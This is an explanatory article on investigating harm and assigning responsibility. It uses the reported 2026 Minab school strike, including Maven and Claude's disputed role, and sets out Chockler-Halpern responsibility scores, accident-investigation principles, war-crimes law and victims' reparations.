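Eddisford asks for one sentence of explanation whether the officer follows the tool or overrides it, to keep the penalties even. Each month a supervisor reviews five randomly chosen decisions that followed the tool and five that overrode it, judging each by what the officer could have known at the time. Longo recommends that such reviews distinguish a lack of skill, a culpable violation and a reasonable mistake. Officers who need training get it, and those who made a reasonable mistake do not have their written reasons held against them. The supervisor reads the record before learning whether the flood came, so that the outcome does not bias the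 review.

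## Investigating after harm: the Minab school strike

A decision record like Eddisford's shows what the mayor knew, but after a disaster someone has to compare it with everyone else's records to work out what went wrong. This is especially hard in war, because the government under suspicion may hold most of the evidence.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. UN investigators hold the United States responsible, as do officials from the Pentagon's inquiry who have spoken to reporters. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. American planners had prepared the day's attacks with the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software made by Palantir, and people were soon arguing about whether the software or its users were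 at fault.

### The order of an inquiry

An inquiry should establish the facts before it judges anyone. It can do this in five steps:

1. Preserve the records. Investigators copy the messages, database entries, staff rosters and the exact version of the software before anyone repairs or updates it.
2. Reconstruct what each person could know at the time. A fact in the organisation's files may never have reached the person who needed it.
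3. Find the causal contributions, by asking how the outcome would have changed if each person or component had acted differently.
4. Compare each person's conduct with the duties they had been given beforehand.
5. Decide whether each failure came from overload, a culpable breach or a reasonable disagreement.

Suppose a gauge in Eddisford stops reporting, the duty officer doesn't follow it up, and people drown. If she was alone and taking 40 calls an hour, she was overloaded, and the inquiry should ask who planned the shift. If she had time and ignored the procedure, her breach was culpable. If she phoned the lock-keeper instead because she trusted his reading more, a competent colleague might have done the same. The inquiry can't tell from the deaths alone which explanation is right.

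An investigator who starts by looking for a culprit will probably blame the person closest to the harm. Hindsight makes this worse, because the one warning that mattered now stands out from the hundreds that arrived the same night.

### Finding causes and finding fault

Aviation separates finding the causes of an accident from assigning blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an aircraft accident safety investigation is to prevent further accidents. A mechanic who fears prison for forgetting a bolt has a reason to keep quiet, even though the same bolt may be missing from other aircraft. In the United States, people suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence.

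A safety report can explain a death in full and still leave the family with nobody to hold to account. Holding someone to account takes another inquiry, with the power to judge people and impose consequences. The two inquiries can share computer logs and physical evidence, but confidential statements should stay with the safety investigators. The other inquiry can interview the same people again with the usual legal protections.

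A safety inquiry should give victims an explanation they can understand and evidence that someone has fixed the problem. An inquiry into fault should tell them who made which decision, whether it was wrongful and what will happen as a result.

This separation fails if nobody investigates fault. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* quotes an official as saying that the Army had investigated the facts of the attack, not wrongdoing, and that investigating wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The investigators recommended no disciplinary action.

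Yet their report, nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted, also concluded that the military had made every effort to prevent deaths and injuries, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Because the investigators didn't look for wrongdoing, their report can't clear anyone of it. The Army briefed the soldiers' families in person, but several relatives complained of a lack of accountability. A wounded officer, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has called for an outside investigation.

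### Scoring a causal contribution

Lawyers often test whether something caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. This test fails when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the harm. The harm would still have happened without any one of them, so neither appears to be a cause.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a solution in 2004. They give each cause a *degree of responsibility* of

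1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the fewest other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive. A factor is decisive if changing it alone would prevent the harm.

Suppose a faulty flood forecast reaches the mayor only because three checks fail: the software accepts an old reading, the duty officer doesn't notice it, and the hydrologist doesn't compare it with other gauges. Any one of these checks would have stopped the error, so each failure is already decisive. *k* is therefore 0, and each failure scores 1.

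Now suppose a street gets no phone alert because the local mast has lost power and a clerk has entered the wrong postcode. Fixing the mast would restore the alert only if someone had already corrected the postcode. That is one other change, so *k* is 1 and the mast scores 1/2. The postcode error scores 1/2 for the same reason.

The scores don't have to add up to one. Those of the three failed checks add up to three, so the scores are no use for dividing a compensation bill. They don't measure fault either. A storm that cuts the power to a mast gets the same score as a careless clerk, and the clerk's score would rise from 1/2 to 1 if the mast had been working, even though the clerk would have been just as careless.

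If all eleven members of a council vote for a reckless threshold, five of them would have to change sides before any one vote became decisive, so each member scores 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each member of the majority scores 1. Treating these scores as measures of fault would therefore encourage politicians to seek unanimous decisions to reduce their own blame.

Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which averages a person's possible responsibility scores, weighted by how likely the person thought each situation was. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle holds a live bullet, the person with that rifle scores 1 for responsibility and the other nine score 0. If nobody knows who has the bullet, each person's degree of blame is 1/10. This is closer to the ordinary idea of blame, but it assigns too little blame to people who never tried to find out the facts. An investigator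 can correct for this by basing the weights on what the person should have known.

### The school and the death toll

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the school's site had been inside the IRGC compound until a dividing wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, Military Times reports.

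In September, Bloomberg published a detailed account of the Pentagon's inquiry. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), apparently the same story, describes a 2018 satellite image that shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation that Military Times cites.

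Sources disagree about how many people died. The UN investigators counted at least 156 deaths at the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) gives a toll of at least 165. In March, the UN human rights chief said 168 people had reportedly been killed, including pupils, teachers and other staff (OHCHR, *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk*, 2026). Iranian state media give the same total. Kumar's *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026) puts the toll at 175 or more.

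The highest count, 168 students and 14 teachers, comes from ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). That count probably includes the teachers twice, because Türk's figure of 168 already included them. The Los Angeles Times reports that at least 123 of the dead were children.

Accounts of the attack itself also differ. The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds, while Orenstein says three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession.

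### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

The US military began investigating in March. By 11 March, the New York Times had reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026). ARY News took this to mean that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but later reports contradict that.

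The Pentagon had still released nothing by July, when members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, Donald Trump told Fox News he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon said the strike was still under investigation. By early December, it had apparently still not published a report.

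Most public knowledge of the targeting process therefore comes from anonymous sources. Some of the Los Angeles Times' sources were directly involved in the investigation, which makes them better placed than most. But they may have reasons to stress one failure over another, and outsiders can't check their account against the documents.

A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir had also changed Maven since the attack, adding functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These functions could prevent another such error, but an inquiry needs a copy of Maven as it was on 28 February to establish what the users saw.

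### Human error in March, over-reliance on AI in September

In the first weeks after the strike, many critics blamed AI. In March, Albergotti (2026) gave a different account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or failed to add it to the targeting database. The site had probably been on a target list the US had compiled over decades. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can process far more information than people.

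The officials in the September account agree that the intelligence was out of date, but they say some analysts had noticed changes at the site. One detected them as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The main database still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and the site entered Maven with that label. It eventually became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

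The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The Los Angeles Times says it isn't clear why the staff expected this.

The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because in both the mistake began with an old record that people had failed to correct. The September account adds a possible reason why nobody caught the mistake later, and it deserves more weight on this point because its sources had worked on the inquiry. Albergotti's argument about what AI could have noticed shows that software might have helped if someone had asked it to compare old and new images, but not that relying on Maven did no harm.

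Maven's accuracy at identifying objects has little bearing on this case. Military Times cites 2024 Pentagon data suggesting that Maven was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. But the school was apparently already on file as a military site, so nobody needed Maven to recognise it in an image.

### What the reviewers could know

Human approval of the target did not prevent the mistake. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's report, says that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders reviewed the target, and that confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout.

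Several reviews protect against an error only if they can fail independently. Three independent reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together miss only 0.8%. But if all three rely on the same database entry, they can all miss a mistake in it. If the entry lists a school as an "IRGC facility", for example, a lawyer who relies on it may give legal advice that would be sound for an IRGC facility but is wrong for a school.

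The reviewers also worked quickly. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the New Indian Express reports that staff had only days to assess and approve that many. A single team working round the clock for three days would have had about four minutes per target. No published account gives the number of teams, so the actual time per target may have been much longer. The Los Angeles Times reports that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

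Albergotti says that an internet search could have revealed the school. Whether a reviewer should have searched depends on how much time they had and whether anything on the screen suggested that the record was old. For example, the reviewers would be much harder to excuse if Maven displayed "last reviewed 2015" beside the entry than if it displayed no date.

### What Palantir and Anthropic say

A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that neither the data in Maven nor the job of spotting faults in the intelligence was the company's responsibility, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts supported part of this, saying that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They also said that users of such tools often develop a working understanding that differs from the contract.

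That difference could matter more than the contract's wording. Palantir employs former senior officers, some of whom work at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running. If they knew that users expected Maven to catch old intelligence, Palantir had good reason to warn the users that it wouldn't. Palantir has a much better defence if the users never mentioned this expectation, but no published evidence establishes whether they did.

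The functions that Palantir added later suggest that such a check was technically possible, but they don't prove that the company had a duty to provide one in February. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but reports disagree about its role. Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises documents. Military Times says Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Neither article quotes Anthropic about the Minab strike.

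If Claude only summarised documents, investigators would ask whether any of those documents mentioned the school. If it ranked targets, they would also ask whether it had moved the school up the list. The New Indian Express notes that no published report establishes that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has said that people kept final authority.

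Most of the open questions have an answer somewhere in the records of the US government or its suppliers:

| Open question | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| When did anyone last check the site's classification? | The change history of the main intelligence database |
| Did anyone who could correct the record see the 2019 note? | Access logs from the analyst's system |
| Did Maven show the age of the record? | A working copy of the February version |
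| What did Claude do with this target, if anything? | Its instructions, source documents and output |
| How long did each reviewer have? | Time stamps and staff rosters |
| Did Palantir know what users expected of Maven? | Training materials, support requests and emails |

### Causes and their scores

Chockler and Halpern's method can show which of these uncertainties matter most. A failure scores 1 if changing it alone would have prevented the strike on the school, and 1/2 or less if something else would also have had to change.

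| Reported failure | When it would score 1 | Support in the published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The main database listed the school as a military site | Planners would have removed a known school from the list | Strong: military experts told Albergotti that they would have |
| The 2019 note stayed in a separate system | Someone would have corrected the record after seeing the note | Plausible, but unknown |
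| Some users expected Maven to flag old data | They would otherwise have checked the record themselves | Unknown |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | A review would have revealed the school | Unclear, according to the Los Angeles Times |
| Planners had little time | More time would have led someone to question the record | Doubtful if confidence was as high as reported |

The missing review by civilian-harm specialists had two reported causes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials said there had also been a decision not to involve the team in planning. Suppose a review would have revealed the school. If either the cuts or the decision would have been enough to prevent the review, each scores 1/2. If the remaining specialist would have had time to review the site, the cuts didn't prevent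 the review, and the decision alone scores 1.

Someone who did nothing unlawful can also have a high score. The host of the blog Lawfire, introducing Boothby's legal analysis *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026), notes that the strike has raised questions about why Iran would place a school next to a military facility. If the school had been elsewhere, the missiles would not have killed the children, so its location also scores 1. But this doesn't excuse the attacker, because the law of armed conflict requires each side to take precautions to protect civilians even if the other side has failed to.

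### Overload, breach or disagreement

Investigators then need to compare what each person did with what their job required. The published accounts don't say who had to pass on the analyst's note or recheck old entries. If nobody was assigned these tasks, the fault lies mainly with the people who designed the process. The analyst may have done everything the job required by writing the note.

Reviewers who had only minutes for each target may have been overloaded. If so, the inquiry should look at who set the pace. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the final days of February, which left less time to complete the target list. A government may decide that speed is worth extra risk in a war, but the people who make that decision should answer for it.

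Reviews by civilian-harm specialists had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory, so skipping one may not have broken any rule. Hegseth had the authority to reduce the number of specialists, and Congress can ask him what was supposed to replace their checks. This is a political question that would remain even if every officer had followed the procedure.

A culpable breach would require more, such as an officer who knew the record was unreliable and approved the target anyway. No published account identifies such an officer. There is also little sign of reasonable disagreement, because nobody reports that the reviewers argued about the site. If confidence was as high as officials say, the reviewers didn't know there was anything to dispute.

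### When a state is reckless but no single person is

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* explains that the duty also exists in customary international law, which binds states that haven't ratified it. Commanders who attack from a distance usually rely on intelligence from others, but they still have to assess how reliable it is.

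On 17 September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, so neither a stray missile nor an attack on the neighbouring base explained the damage, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The investigators studied satellite images, photographs and videos, and interviewed 73 people for their whole report, which also covers abuses by Iran's government.

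The mission found that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly, not just carelessly, as The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports. It also said the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials in the Los Angeles Times instead trace the error to the site's old classification. Both accounts could be true, but checking whether a commander is in a building is different from checking what the building is used for.

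The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department said it gave them no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission. Rona (2026) offers a more detailed criticism in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* and thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

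A state can break the rules on precautions even if no individual has committed a crime, because it is responsible for its armed forces as a whole. Therefore, the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) first examine whether the strike violated the law of armed conflict in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. They consider US accountability separately in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

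To convict an individual, prosecutors would have to show what that person knew. The mission wrote that "the US" was aware of the risk, but the knowledge may have been spread among many people. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019, and the commander who approved the target seven years later may never have heard of the analyst's note. Combining their knowledge may be a fair way to judge a state that failed to connect its own databases, but it doesn't show that either person was reckless.

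Lawyers also disagree about whether a reckless attack can be a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to attack civilians "intentionally". Kumar argues that the Minab strike may still have been criminal if it resulted from recklessness. The same dispute followed a 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed 42 people. *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (Opinio Juris, 2016) considers a claim that there are precedents for prosecuting reckless acts as war crimes, and calls the answer complicated. The US military disciplined 16 people over Kunduz but brought no criminal charges. It did publish a redacted report within seven months.

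The number of children who died can't settle the question of guilt either, because the law almost always defines such war crimes by what the attacker did and not by the result, as *The conduct of hostilities attack effects and criminal accountability* explains. The result is evidence, but it is rarely conclusive, since a reckless attack can hit an empty building and a careful one can kill people whom nobody could have known about.

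Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former Centcom intelligence director, said after the strike that a commander would ultimately be held responsible for such attacks, "not a machine or a software engineer". By that standard, the commander should be the first to explain the attack. But holding only the commander responsible would leave out whoever kept the databases separate, set the schedule or removed the civilian-harm specialists.

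Even with strong evidence, prosecutors would need a court with jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so it isn't currently an option, the legal scholar Heidi Matthews says in Tehran Times' *AI is shortening the “kill chain” in Iran war*. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction without joining, but this would probably expose its own officials to investigation. Yeni Şafak's *UN mission finds 'reasonable grounds' for US war crimes in Iran* reports that the UN mission has called for other countries to use universal jurisdiction, which lets their courts try foreigners for certain crimes committed abroad. Those courts would still need suspects and evidence, and the Pentagon holds much of the evidence.

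### What the families can claim

The UN mission also called for full reparations for victims. Under international law, a state that violates the law of armed conflict must pay compensation, but usually to the other state. According to most writers and court decisions, as summarized in a casebook by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), individual victims have no right of their own to this money. The families in Minab would therefore depend for compensation on their own government, which the mission accuses of crimes against humanity.

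Iran has started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries over the strike, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was repeating a report from Iranian state television, so the details need independent confirmation. An Iranian vice-president said some cases had been filed and officials were still registering others.

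Such lawsuits face serious obstacles. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims over combat in wartime. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Families of people who died sued the American government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis system, but an American appeals court dismissed their lawsuits in 1992. A case against Palantir could meet the same objection. European courts usually grant foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do. In 2012, the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for Nazi war crimes.

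In 1996, after almost eight years, the United States agreed in a settlement with Iran to pay $61.8 million to the families of the airliner's Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. The United States could do the same for the families in Minab much sooner, since a government can pay before anyone has decided who was at fault.

Paying the families would not explain why the missiles hit the school. In June, Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) said families were owed truth and justice and still had no answers about who was responsible. Some of the findings may have to stay secret to protect intelligence sources. But the Pentagon could probably publish when someone last checked the site's record, why nobody acted on the 2019 note, and how much time each reviewer had, without revealing much that would help an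 enemy.
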